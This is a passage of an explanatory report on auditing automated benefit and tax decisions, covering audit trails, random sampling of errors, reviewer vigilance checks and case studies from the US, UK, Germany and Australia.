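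Checking 20 planted errors a month would take a reviewer less than seven hours. If the reviewer caught 14, the estimated catch rate would be 70 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 85 per cent. One bad month is therefore not enough reason for a manager to discipline anyone. After five months and 100 planted errors, the same catch rate would narrow the range to roughly 60 to 78 per cent.

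The office can use the same files to test its first rule. Reviewers would see the router's choice from the start for a random half of the planted errors, and only after recording their own choice of queue for the other half. After ten months there would be 100 of each, which would usually be enough to detect a difference of about 20 percentage points in the share of errors caught. If hiding the router's choice at first made no difference, the office could drop the rule.

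Researchers successfully used deliberate errors to measure vigilance in the experiments with teachers and with the Los Angeles caseworkers. None of the studies described here used them as a routine check in a benefits office, so their long-term effect on reviewers is unknown. Planted errors must also be as hard to spot as real ones if the office is to use the catch rate to estimate what its reviewers miss. In that case, a reviewer who catches 60 per cent of planted errors and finds 90 real misroutes in a month has probably let about 60 others through.

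## The record needed to reconstruct and correct a case

When a reviewer catches a misrouted application, the router may already have sent a warning about the applicant to another office, and the rule that caused the mistake is still in use. Staff need the case's audit trail to correct both the warning and the rule.

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) bases its approach on English administrative law, in which judges mostly examine how an official reached a decision rather than whether the result was right. It calls for records of the whole process, from buying the software to the consequences of its decisions, because problems often begin outside the model. Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021) also calls for records that connect what a system did with how people built it and for what purpose. Cobbe and colleagues leave each organisation to decide exactly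 what to record, so an office has to work this out from the questions its staff will ask.

### Six questions and the fields that answer them

| Question | Fields to record |
|---|---|
| What information did the system have? | Value, source and date of each item; anything missing or unused |
| Which version acted? | Version of the form, rules or model; threshold in force |
| Why did the case go where it did? | The rule or score that decided; a one-sentence reason if a person acted |
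| Who saw it? | Everyone who opened the file, and what the screen showed them |
| What did anyone change? | Old value, new value, evidence and the person responsible |
| Who else received the result? | Recipient, content, time and confirmation |

Each entry also needs its own number, a time and a case number. The case number is easy to forget. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes core fields for the event, time, system, actor, model, dataset and deployment. It has no separate field for a case, because its audit trail mainly follows changes to the software. An office that copied these fields unchanged could tell which version was running on a given date, but would struggle to find out how that version handled a particular applicant's case.

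Cobbe and colleagues insist on recording what actually happens, because daily practice often departs from the written procedure. If software adds "form checked" whenever an investigator closes a file, the entry doesn't show whether anyone checked the form. The field for what the screen showed matters for the same reason. In Allegheny County, researchers could study the faulty risk scores only because they could compare the scores staff saw with the correct ones.

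Some information enters a file with no record of its source. One interviewee in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described people copying AI-generated text into their work without recording where it came from. An investigator who pastes a chatbot's summary of a bank statement into a file should label it, or the record will list the investigator as its author.

Technical standards for logging are nearly ready. The draft international standard ISO/IEC 24970 requires log entries for routine operation, automated checks and human interventions, according to *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association VDE. For errors, the draft lists codes, severity, failed operations, retries, fallback, escalation and recovery. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the standard had reached its final draft and a related European standard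 was out for comment. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gives June 2027 as the publication date of the European edition.

An office could follow the draft and still learn little about misrouting. Misrouting produces no error code, because the router is working as designed. The first sign is usually a person moving the case, so the office has to make sure that the move is logged with a reason.

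### One case from arrival to correction

In this example from the invented office, an applicant earned £600 in May and also received £400 in late overtime pay for April. She explained this on the form and attached a payslip.

| No. | Time | Who or what acted | Event | Information used | Sent to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mon 1 June, 09:12 | Online form, version 8 | Received the application and set the filing date | £600 declared for May; note on late overtime; payslip | Router |
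| 2 | Mon, 09:13 | Data match, version 2.1 | Found £400 more than she declared | Payroll record: £1,000 paid in May | Router |
| 3 | Mon, 09:13 | Router, version 3.4 | Chose investigation because the gap exceeded £250 | Entries 1 and 2, but not the note or payslip | Investigators; council housing office, with the marker "under investigation" |
| 4 | Tue 2 June, 10:40 | Investigator 27 | Opened the file and overrode the router: "Note explains the gap, but nobody has checked the payslip" | Form and note | Caseworkers; reviewer |
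| 5 | Tue, 10:41 | Case system, version 5 | Blocked re-routing and demands for evidence | Entry 4 | Applicant's online account |
| 6 | Wed 3 June, 11:05 | Caseworker 14 | Accepted the case; moved £400 from May to April | Payslip | Data-matching team |
| 7 | Wed, 11:30 | Caseworker 14 | Approved the claim from 1 June and withdrew the marker | Entries 1 and 6 | Applicant; payments; housing office |
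| 8 | Fri 5 June, 14:20 | Housing officer 3 | Removed the marker and restarted a rent application, on hold since 2 June | Entry 7 | Caseworker 14 |

The third entry contains the mistake. The router had the explanation but did not use it, and the office can tell only because the entry lists unused information. The investigator's override leaves that entry in place. If staff had instead replaced "investigation" with "caseworker", the office would have lost its evidence that the router was wrong.

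The applicant spent just over a day in the wrong queue, well within the office's limit, but her rent application made no progress for three days. Most of that delay happened in a different office, after an investigator had corrected the routing. A manager who looked only at transfer times would have missed the delay in the other office.

### Sending the correction to every copy

The GDPR's duty to pass on corrections is hard to fulfil if nobody knows who received the error. Cobbe and colleagues recommend recording a decision's consequences, including any new process it starts, and what the organisation disclosed, to whom, when and in what form. With these records, the caseworker can list the recipients of the wrong marker.

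Suppose the office sends a wrong marker to four bodies and each passes it on to three more, making 16 copies. If each body corrects its copy and forwards the correction nine times out of ten, about 90 per cent of the first four copies will be corrected but only 81 per cent of the other 12, leaving nearly three wrong copies on average.

The office therefore asks each recipient to confirm that it has corrected its copy, told everyone it passed the marker to, and reversed anything it did as a result. It keeps the correction open until all have replied, and a manager telephones any that have not replied within five working days. The third step is the easiest to forget. *From Observability to Significance in Distributed Information Systems* (2019) distinguishes tracing an event to its cause from returning a system to an earlier state, which may be impossible even when the cause can be traced.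 Deleting the marker would not have restarted the rent application, so a housing officer had to restart it.

Running the data match again can also undo a correction. The payroll record in the example is accurate, because the employer did pay £1,000 in May, so a second match will find the same £400 gap and could send the applicant back to investigation. The caseworker's correction has to include an instruction that the matching software can process, such as "gap explained for May, see payslip". Anyone who uses old cases to train or test the router also needs the correction, or the wrong referral will count as an example of a suspicious application.

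Other bodies could look up the marker in one shared register instead of keeping copies. A correction would then reach all of them, but so would an error, and the trail would still have to show who had acted on it.

### Versions of rules, models and thresholds

Suppose the office lowered the router's threshold from £500 to £250 in April, when it replaced version 3.3 with version 3.4. Under the old version, the applicant's £400 gap would not have triggered an investigation. Staff can discover this only if the office keeps every version and records its start date, the reason for the change, the test results and who approved it.

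Ojewale and colleagues treat such approvals as part of the trail. They also want a record of waivers, which permit departures from a normal control for a limited time or purpose. In a hypothetical example, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Investigators need to know which model, instructions and settings were in use, but the information is scattered across software logs, configuration files and emails.

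Each routing entry has to state which version of the router was used, because the date alone is not enough to identify it. If the office tries a new router on half of its applications first, two people who apply in the same minute may get different versions. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) argues that tracing a change is different from judging whether it was justified. For example, the entry "threshold lowered to catch more fraud, approved by the head of investigations" satisfies most record-keeping rules. To judge the change, a later reviewer would also need to see the estimate of how many honest applicants it would send to investigation, or to know that nobody made one.

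### Replaying a case

Staff can use the old data and versions to rerun a case, changing one thing at a time. The table shows four replays of the example, all run in a test system that cannot affect the applicant.

| Data | Router version | Queue | What staff learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.4 | Investigation | The record reproduces the original result |
| Corrected | 3.4 | Automatic approval | The misdated overtime was enough to cause the referral |
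| Original | 3.3, with the £500 threshold | Automatic approval | The April change was also necessary for it |
| Original | 3.5, a proposed version that sends explained gaps to caseworkers | Caseworkers | The new rule would have avoided the investigation |

Staff should always begin by replaying the original data with the original version. If the result differs from what happened, something is missing from the record, and they can't trust the other replays.

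Replaying the case does not determine which remedy is best. Restoring the £500 threshold would have spared this applicant, but it would also let through people who are hiding £400. The proposed version avoids that problem, but fraudsters could learn to write plausible notes, so a caseworker still has to check the payslip.

An office that buys its router needs a contract that lets it inspect and rerun old versions for as long as people can challenge the results. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian applicant who could not find out how an automated system had calculated rent subsidies because a supplier owned the software.

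Replay is less reliable if the router is a language model. These models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same application can produce different answers. Reducing the randomness does not always remove the variation, and a provider may alter or withdraw the model. The office must therefore save the original output word for word, together with the model version, instructions, settings and any documents the model looked up. Asking the model afterwards why it chose a queue produces a new text, which may be unrelated to the original choice.

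Staff can still replay such a case many times with each version of the data and compare how often the model refers it for investigation. Suppose it does so in 12 of 20 runs with the original data and in 3 of 20 with the corrected data. The wrong data almost certainly made a referral more likely. But the model might have referred this applicant anyway, so the office should not tell her that the data error caused the referral.

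AI agents, which carry out several steps by themselves, need a longer record. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026), a study of one such agent, lists inputs, intermediate decisions, use of memory and calls to other software as items to record. If an agent opens the wrong applicant's payslip in its second step, the mistake will not appear in a log of only its final answer.

### Protecting the trail from later changes

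Someone might edit the record to hide an embarrassing mistake. Ojewale and colleagues guard against this with a hash chain. For each entry, software calculates a short code, or hash, from the entry's contents and the previous entry's code. If someone later changed the third entry in the example to show that the router had used the note, anyone who recalculated the chain would find that the entry's code no longer matched.

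A simple chain has two weaknesses. An administrator who controls the whole file could change an entry and recalculate every later code. Deleting the last few entries also leaves a shorter chain that looks intact. Ojewale and colleagues suggest adding digital signatures or an outside time-stamping service, which make such tampering harder. The invented office uses a simpler method, sending the latest code each evening to its external auditor, who keeps a copy.

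None of this ensures that an entry is true. If an investigator writes a false reason, the chain will preserve it. Ojewale and colleagues built a small working version of their system to show that it is practical, but their bank and hospital cases are hypothetical, so they have not shown that it makes real investigations faster or more accurate.

### How much to keep, and for how long

Data protection law also requires an office to keep no more personal data than it needs. A trail that recorded everything would hold intimate details of people's lives. Cobbe and colleagues warn that police or surveillance agencies might want it, and that too much information can hide what matters. At eight entries per application, the invented office would create 80,000 entries a month. A computer can easily handle that many, but an auditor would need a good search function.

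The office needs to keep what the applicant sent, not only the information that the router used. In the example, the router used two income figures, and the evidence that it was wrong was in the note and payslip, which it did not use. The office needs only one copy of what the applicant sent, because each log entry can refer to it. Fewer people need access to that copy than to the log.

This arrangement also lets the office delete the payslip without breaking the chain, because the log entry and its hash stay in place. However, a hash of a single figure does not hide it well, since anyone could try every amount from £0 to £5,000 until one matched. Combining the figure with a long random number before calculating the hash prevents this, provided that the office deletes that number along with the document.

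The legal minimum is six months, and the draft ISO standard reserves long-term storage for logs needed for legal or regulatory purposes. The invented office counts the retention period from when a case closes rather than when an event occurs. It keeps the trail and the documents until one year after the last deadline for an appeal or a repayment demand, and pauses the retention period while a correction is open. The office keeps each version of the router until it has deleted the last case that version handled, because nobody could replay the case without it.

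The record also covers what staff do. *Accountability Capture*, by Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, surveyed 100 practitioners and found evidence that some employees resist this kind of record-keeping. Software can log when an investigator opens a file, but only the investigator can explain why they moved it. If managers use the record to rank people by speed, investigators may write whatever takes the least time. The office therefore lets managers use the record to correct cases and find faulty rules, but not to compare how fast people work, and it logs every search of the record.

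### Checking a notice against the law

The applicant often sees only the part of this record that gives the reason for a decision, the notice. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, built a system that checks whether that reason fits the law, and tried it on CalFresh, California's food stamp program. A language model translates the state's rules into formal logic, with a reference to the source of each rule, and also translates the reason in the notice. A program called a solver then tests whether the rules, the reason, the facts of the case and the outcome can all be true together.

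In one case, San Diego County stopped a man's benefits because his gross income exceeded the limit for a household of one. His monthly income was $2,678.41 ($728.11 in wages and $1,950.30 in unemployment benefit) and the limit was $2,082, so the solver found the notice consistent. When the researchers changed the outcome to "eligible" and left the reason alone, the solver reported a contradiction and identified the income rule.

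They repeated this with 50 appeal cases, each in its original form and with the outcome reversed. The system classified about 98 per cent of the 100 versions correctly. It was worse at finding the rule that a faulty notice broke, scoring 0.83 for citizenship cases but only 0.51 for income, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

The test used errors that are easy to catch, such as a notice that approves a claim because the income is too high. A caseworker would probably spot that contradiction without help. Notices that apply the right rule to a wrong fact are more dangerous. A Robodebt letter would have passed if someone had entered the averaged income as a fact. The researchers say that the system judges the explanation, not whether the decision was right, and no agency has used it.

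The short reason in the San Diego notice also did not identify which income limit the county had applied. The hearing record gives two limits for a household of one, $1,354 under the ordinary rule and $2,082 for people who qualify under a more generous one. The man was over both, but someone with $1,700 would be over only the lower limit and could not tell from that reason which one the county had used. A checker would help most here by making the county name the limit and the income figure before sending the notice.

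Such a check would not have helped the applicant in the worked example. The office gave her no notice when the router sent her case to investigation, so there was no stated reason to test.

### What a public register leaves out

Some governments publish registers of the algorithms they use. The applicant might learn from a register that the office uses a router, but she would need the audit trail of her own case to learn that a £250 threshold sent her to investigation and that the housing office had received a marker.

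Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 systems in it, from 42 federal bodies. About 86 per cent of the systems are intended for use by government employees. The entries describe technical capabilities and expected savings in some detail, but rarely explain how staff learn to interpret the output, how they hand cases over or how they review them. Many do not mention that the system could be wrong. Almost a quarter do not specify what data the system uses.

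The most worrying example is the border agency's Fuzzy Search, which flags high-risk travellers and goods using 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register. Its entry contains almost nothing about what officers do with a flag. They may be free to ignore it or required to carry out a check, and a traveller would need to know which in order to challenge the flag.

The register may also omit whole systems. Das and colleagues could not find Chinook, a tool that immigration staff use to process visa applications, though they say it may be listed under another name. They also cite a separate count of 303 automated government tools, of which only 4 per cent had a publicly available assessment.

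Das and colleagues conclude that the register offers visibility without a way to contest decisions. Their evidence supports this for the entries, but they studied only the register and could not see how officers work, so some of the missing procedures may exist in internal manuals. Their figures also count translation and legal research tools alongside border screening, although a vague entry for a translation tool matters much less than one for Fuzzy Search. Only about 21 per cent of the systems use personal information.

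Publishing individual trails in a register would expose people's private lives, but the register could explain how people can obtain their own. In the invented office's register, the entry for each system that affects individual cases states what the trail records, how long the office keeps it, which other bodies receive the results and whom to ask for a copy. An applicant whose rent application has stalled for no apparent reason would then know where to look for the cause.

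## Finding errors that nobody reports

An audit trail helps only once somebody knows which case to open. In the worked example, an investigator spotted the mistake the next day. But nobody has a reason to look at the 40 misrouted applications that the invented office approves automatically each month, and complaints are unlikely to reveal them.

### Why complaints are a poor measure

To complain, a person has to know about a decision, suspect it is wrong, and have the time, language skills and confidence to dispute it. Some people drop out at each stage, but fewer do if they have an adviser. Suppose a router wrongly sends 100 people to investigation in each of two towns. If 40 of them complain in the town with an advice centre and 5 in the town without one, a manager who counts complaints would think the router was eight times worse in the first town, and would think it had improved if the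 advice centre closed.

Few people report a mistake in their own favour, and many are unable to. DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) estimates that in 2025–26 the department overpaid about £1 billion in Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, to people it would not reasonably expect to know they should report a change.

People also miss out on money without knowing it, so they don't appeal. According to the National Audit Office, claimants went without £3.7 billion in 2025–26 because of their own mistakes, three times the amount officials underpaid by mistake.

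### Sampling every queue

An office can find unreported errors by checking a random sample of all its cases. If 1 per cent of cases were wrong, the chance of drawing 299 correct ones in a row would be 0.99 to the power of 299, or just under 5 per cent. An auditor who finds no errors in 299 cases can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 1 per cent. For other sample sizes in which no errors are found, the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of cases checked.

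If the auditor's monthly sample of 300 contains no misrouted applications, the error rate could still be 1 per cent, which is 60 people a month out of 6,000 automatic approvals. The true number in the invented office is 40, or 0.67 per cent. At that rate, the sample will contain no misrouted applications in about one month in eight. The auditor should therefore also combine the monthly results. If the auditor found 24 misrouted applications in a year's 3,600 checks, the rate would probably lie between 0.4 and 1 per cent, provided that it had stayed the same all year.

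Each queue needs its own sample, because the same number of checks reveals much more in some queues than in others.

| Queue | True share misrouted | Expected in a sample of 100 | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic approval | 0.67% | 0.7 | 51% |
| Caseworkers | 2% | 2 | 13% |
| Investigation | 20% | 20 | Almost nil |

A hundred checks are plenty for a first look at the investigation queue but nearly useless for automatic approvals. An auditor who pooled these three samples would report a misrouting rate of 7.6 per cent instead of the true 3 per cent, because investigation supplies a third of the sample but only a tenth of the applications. To get the overall rate, the auditor has to weight each queue's result by the number of applications in that queue.

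Auditors also make mistakes. If the invented office's auditor wrongly faults one correct routing in a hundred, a sample of 300 automatic approvals will produce about three false errors alongside the two real ones. A second person should confirm each error before it is counted. If quality reviewers check only whether staff followed the procedure, they will pass an unlawful cancellation when the procedure itself is unlawful.

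### A second decision made blind

To find errors that one reviewer would miss, the office needs two people to decide the same cases separately, without seeing each other's answers or the router's, and a third to settle any disagreement. Confirming only the errors that one reviewer found would not reveal the ones that reviewer missed.

Their results also make it possible to estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose the first checker finds 40 errors and the second finds 30, with 20 in common. The second has found half of the 40 errors the first one found. If the second has also found half of all the errors, the total is 60 (40 × 30 ÷ 20). Together they have found 50, so about 10 remain. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking some animals and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch.

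The estimate will be too low if the same errors are hard for both checkers to find. If 60 of 100 errors are visible in the file and the other 40 appear only when someone telephones the applicant, two checkers who never telephone could get the numbers above and conclude that there were only 60 errors. The estimate will be too high if one checker concentrates on income and the other on rent, because they will find few of the same errors. If they had 5 errors in common instead of 20, the estimate would be 240.

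A small overlap also makes the estimate unstable, even when the checkers work independently. An overlap of 15 would give 80 errors, and one of 25 would give 48. In most offices, a lack of independence is the more likely problem, because colleagues share the same training and read the same files, so a manager should treat the estimate as a minimum.

### Random checks that German tax law requires

German tax law makes random checks a condition of automation. Tax offices may use a risk filter to select which returns an official looks at, but the filter must also pick "a sufficient number of cases" at random for officials to review comprehensively. The law doesn't define what number is sufficient or what makes a review comprehensive.

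In Rhineland-Palatinate, the tax administration first selected 3 per cent of income tax cases at random for checking, then cut the share to 2 per cent to match the other states. With more than 1.3 million assessments a year, that still gives a very large sample of about 26,000. The state's auditors examined 488 of these checks for *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz, 2020) and found defects in 60 per cent. Officials had treated the cases no more thoroughly than any others, and in four out of five they had made no inquiries about the facts.

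The 60 per cent includes cases in which an official failed to ask a necessary question, so it does not mean that 60 per cent of tax bills were wrong. Where the auditors could calculate the mistake, the offices had set tax about €184,000 too low and less than €9,000 too high. Taxpayers' objections would have revealed hardly any of that.

Careless random checks also mislead the people who maintain the filter. Working groups of federal and state officials rely mostly on the randomly selected cases to decide which rules to change nationwide. If officials catch only 40 per cent of the errors in a random sample, a true error rate of 5 per cent will look like 2 per cent. Tripling the sample would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it.

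The tax administration replied that officials had handled most of the cases before it began new training, and that results were already improving. The auditors still wanted written rules telling officials to ask for documents, pursue small sums as well as large ones, and not accept a claim just because it is plausible. They also suggested a second signature from a manager.

Bavaria's finance ministry refused to set up special teams to check the quality of the random cases, saying that no evidence from across the states showed that such teams helped. Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer* (2023) points out that only one state, North Rhine-Westphalia, had such teams, so evidence of that kind could hardly exist. The auditors' objection to the ministry's reasoning was a good one, but they had no evidence that the teams worked either.

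### What Britain's sample leaves out

Britain's DWP takes a much smaller sample and examines it more closely. For the 2025–26 estimates, specially trained staff from an independent team reviewed 3,998 randomly selected Universal Credit claims, 0.07 per cent of the total, according to DWP's *Background information and methodology note*. They found that 24 in 100 claims were incorrect, with 21 overpaid and 2 underpaid (figures are rounded). A simple random sample of this size would be accurate to within about 1.3 percentage points.

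Until 2021–22, DWP staff checked the State Pension using only the department's own information. When they began contacting pensioners as well, they found types of error they couldn't see before. The invented office's auditor re-sorts applications from the file and would miss such errors too, so each month the auditor should telephone some of the 300 applicants.

An office that measures its own errors also decides who is to blame for them. The National Audit Office has objected since 2018–19 that the DWP sometimes records a "claimant error" when someone wrongly declares income from another benefit, although the department's records already show what that benefit pays. These errors came to £62 million in 2025–26, and the auditors would classify them as official errors. In the worked example, a clerk who recorded the late overtime as the applicant's mistake would hide a fault in the router.

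The British sample also excludes the advances that the DWP's fraud model screens, because advances are not part of the benefit. No sample of people receiving a benefit can include those the office wrongly refused.

### Counting wrongful refusals

The United States samples refusals in its food stamp programme, SNAP. The programme's case and procedural error rate covers households whose benefits a state has denied, ended or suspended. Separately, states review about 50,000 household files a year for payment errors, and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) re-examines about half of them, according to FOX 5 NY's *USDA*.

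That rate was 43.81 per cent nationally in the 2024 fiscal year, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025). It ranged from 7 per cent in South Dakota to 82 per cent in Georgia. An unclear letter or a late notice counts as an error even if the household was ineligible, so the national rate does not mean that states wrongly turned away nearly half of these households.

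USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* breaks down the overall error rate of 44.5 per cent for 2023. The decision was wrong in 17 per cent of cases. The notice was inaccurate in 18 per cent and unclear in 15 per cent, and some notices had both faults. Seventeen per cent is still many wrong refusals, and a bad notice makes a wrong refusal harder to appeal. A designer should copy the American practice of sampling refusals but report wrong decisions and faulty notices separately.

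Separate figures for wrong refusals would also show whether states were turning away eligible families to avoid the new federal penalty for payment errors. USDA says most affected states could start paying that penalty from October 2027. The 2024 figures provide a baseline for the states now buying or planning software: 55 per cent in Florida, 50 in Michigan, 41 in West Virginia and 30 in Nevada. If payment errors fall in these states while wrong refusals rise, part of the savings will have come from refusing eligible families.

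### Whether targeted reviews beat chance

Most cases picked at random are correct, so offices usually prefer to review the ones they suspect are wrong. By spring 2025, the Department for Work and Pensions had reviewed 1,149,940 Universal Credit claims under its Targeted Case Review programme and found 243,600 of them, or 21 per cent, incorrect, including some that were underpaid. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group quoted by IBTimes UK, argues that many people therefore go through an intrusive review unnecessarily.

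Any review programme will check some correct claims, but by their third year the targeted reviews found errors less often than the random sample, in which 24 per cent of claims were incorrect. The targeted reviews found errors in 32 per cent of claims in their first year, 24 per cent in the second and 20 per cent in the third, when agents did four fifths of all the reviews. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) notes that the third-year figure was below what the department had expected.

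A falling rate is normal when a programme starts with the riskiest claims and works outwards, but it should not fall below the average for all claims. The selection may have been no better than chance, or it may have been better but thousands of newly recruited agents missed errors that the specialist team would have caught. The two sets of figures also cover slightly different periods. The DWP could check whether the agents missed errors by having its specialists repeat a few hundred of the agents' reviews, picked at random, without seeing the agents' findings.

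*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors through Predictive Modeling* (Lollo and Wallace, 2026) describes a randomized trial in Connecticut of a model that selects SNAP cases for review. The trial covers about 2,500 reviews, began in August and runs until the end of December. Each week, a computer randomly divides the households that the state has just approved or renewed into two groups. In one group, staff choose cases as before, mainly by benefit size, though they have some discretion to pick cases that look error-prone. In the other, the model picks the 60 cases with the highest scores. All the chosen cases get the same full review of income and expenses.

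The main outcome is the average change in benefit per case. Increases and cuts both count, so finding underpaid families counts in the model's favour. The trial has no results yet. It can reliably detect a difference of $12 per case, a 50 per cent improvement, or a rise of 3.8 percentage points in the share of cases with an error. It could easily miss a 20 per cent improvement over the old method.

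Both groups consist of cases that a person or a system selected for review, so even a clear result will not show how many errors remain among the other cases. Reviewing ten randomly chosen cases a week would have helped to estimate this. If reviewers had found 20 errors in 200 such cases after 20 weeks, the estimated error rate would have been between about 6 and 15 per cent. The trial also leaves out households that the state refused. In 2024, Connecticut's error rate for refusals and terminations was 36 per cent.

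The invented office can use a randomised comparison group to test how its investigation queue affects applicants. Over several months, it takes 500 applications that the router has marked for investigation, sends a random half to investigators as usual and gives the other half to caseworkers. Suppose the investigators refuse 30 per cent and the caseworkers 20 per cent. Because the groups were chosen at random, a gap that large most likely comes from the queue rather than chance. Investigators may be catching more fraud, or honest applicants may be giving up when asked for bank statements. To find out which, the auditor examines a random sample of refusals from both groups.

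Some managers will worry about letting suspicious applications out of investigation, so caseworkers can still send back anyone whose file contains real evidence of fraud. The analyst counts that person in the caseworkers' group regardless of the outcome. Otherwise the group would lose its most doubtful cases and look better than it was.

### Alarms, and the trouble with finding a cause

Overrides and successful appeals are easy to count because staff record them anyway. They are poor estimates of the error rate but useful alarms. The invented office already has an alarm for when investigators return fewer than 100 cases a month. It also needs an upper limit, because a sudden rise may mean that the router has got worse. If investigators usually return about 150 cases a month, chance alone will rarely produce more than 190.

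The manager should break down the figures by rule, region and type of applicant, so that a fault affecting 20 people is not hidden in the total. Appeal results also take time to settle. HMRC's early child benefit counts, for example, were very different from the later ones. An alarm shows only that something has changed, as the dispute over American veterans' disability claims illustrates.

In December 2021, the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) introduced a tool called Automated Decision Support. It collects a veteran's medical records, searches them for keywords and writes a summary for the official who decides the claim. It also judges whether the evidence is complete and, if not, orders a further medical examination. KSL published an investigation by The Beam, a newsroom at Arizona State University, which found that errors in gathering evidence rose from about 66,000 in the 2021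 fiscal year to more than 329,000 in 2026. Over the same period, the tool spread to more offices and medical conditions.

The VA says there is no evidence that the tool causes errors. It counts these errors only when a veteran appeals, and it points out that the number of denials going to its main type of review quadrupled between 2020 and 2026. That growth alone would have raised the error count from 66,000 to 264,000, which would account for most of the increase.

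It does not account for all of it. The share of reviewed decisions that went back for more evidence and reconsideration also rose, from 23 to 35 per cent, and the VA did not answer The Beam's question about the increase. The tool may have made the evidence worse, but lawyers may also have become better at picking winnable cases, reviewers may have become stricter, or claims may have become more complicated. The VA's published statistics do not separate automated errors from human ones.

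In KSL's account, neither side compares the errors with the total number of claims decided. The tool handled nearly 300,000 decisions in 2023 and 50,000 a month by April 2026. Those figures show how fast its use grew, but not whether the claims it handled were more likely to contain errors than other claims.

The VA's best evidence of accuracy is a sample of both approvals and denials, so it does not depend on who appeals. In April 2026, an official told Congress that accuracy in this sample was close to 94 per cent, the highest in two years but below the 96 per cent target. The VA scores each medical condition separately. If errors were independent, a veteran claiming for five conditions would have about a 73 per cent chance of having all five decided correctly. The overall average could also rise even if accuracy fell for the conditions on which staff use the tool.

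In 2025, the VA's appeals board found "significant discrepancies" between an automated summary and a veteran's service treatment records. The VA had refused that veteran's asthma claim without arranging an asthma examination. Staff at three regional offices also told the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, that the tool often missed details. These reports make the VA's flat denial hard to accept, but they do not establish how many of the 329,000 errors came from the tool.

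The VA could measure the tool's effect on evidence errors by randomly assigning some claims to staff who work without it, then checking a sample from each group, whether or not the veterans appeal. If 10 per cent of claims had evidence errors without the tool and 12 per cent with it, about 3,800 claims in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. The tool handles that many in less than three days. But the VA plans to use it on 90 per cent of claims by the end of 2027, and each time it extends the tool to a new condition without a comparison group, the effect becomes harder to measure.

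## Stopping the system and repairing past decisions

An office that notices a pattern of errors often has to decide whether to stop its software before anyone knows the cause. If the pattern is real, the office then has to find the people harmed and restore what they lost. Australia has been doing both since 2024 with its Targeted Compliance Framework, a set of rules and software for penalising unemployed people who miss compulsory tasks such as appointments and job applications.

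The framework began in July 2018, while Robodebt was still running. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy, and another agency, Services Australia, pays benefits and decides on financial penalties. Private companies called providers set most people's tasks and record failures. Someone who repeatedly misses tasks enters the "penalty zone". There, a first failure without a reasonable excuse costs one week's payment and a second costs two. A third ends the benefit, and the person must wait four weeks and apply again.

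### From "must" to "may"

Until April 2022, an official who found no reasonable excuse for a third failure had to cancel the payment. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so the official also had to consider whether cancelling was the right response. It might not be if, for example, someone missed a morning appointment but arrived later that day.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that neither agency changed its software. The system cancelled the payment as soon as an official recorded a failure without an excuse, and officials did not consider the new question themselves. The Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) gives a total of 985 unlawful cancellations between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024, affecting 964 people. In the first report, the number of people can look like 9,642 because the marker for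 footnote 2 directly follows 964.

DEWR's policy staff thought its lawyers knew that the software cancelled payments automatically. The lawyers, who had not designed the new wording to support automation, thought the policy staff understood what it meant. Services Australia came closest to exposing the misunderstanding in April 2021, when its staff asked what removing "must" would change and called a meeting about the draft "critically important". DEWR answered that the bill was meant to support existing practice. Services Australia raised no further concerns, but it could not show the Ombudsman how it had satisfied itself about the change.

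The invented benefits office already requires its legal adviser to review the router's rules before the law changes. That would not have been enough at DEWR, because its lawyers did take part. The adviser also needs to see the software handle a test case. If a DEWR lawyer had asked an official to find no excuse in a test case and then decide against cancelling, the official would have discovered that the system did not allow that decision.

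Quality checks also missed the error. Services Australia's checkers compared decisions with the law, but they too assumed that automatic cancellation was lawful. DEWR tested its software against its own business rules. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), a review DEWR commissioned, found that nobody could trace those rules back to the legislation, so decisions made by software that passed every test could still be unlawful.

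### Ten months from warning to pause

In September 2023, outside lawyers advising DEWR on another matter pointed out the problem. DEWR took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice. It received a draft in March 2024, paused the cancellations on 4 July and received the final advice in September 2024. At the average rate of about 36 cancellations a month, roughly 360 of the 985 came after the first warning, and between 110 and 150 came after the draft.

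The Commonwealth Ombudsman leaves open whether DEWR should have paused in September 2023, but concludes it should have acted without delay once it had the draft. The Ombudsman describes a series of meetings and consultations, but no agreed point at which doubt would lead DEWR to stop the cancellations. In DEWR's defence, a department cannot stop applying an Act of Parliament every time a lawyer raises a question.

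An office can decide in advance how much doubt is enough, using the same reasoning as for suspending payments. Let *q* be the chance that the decisions are unlawful, *H* the harm of an unlawful cancellation, and *L* the money the office would pay during a pause to someone whose benefit it could lawfully have cancelled. Pausing does less damage if *q* × *H* is greater than (1 − *q*) × *L*, which gives this rule:

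**Pause if *q* is above *L*/(*L* + *H*).**

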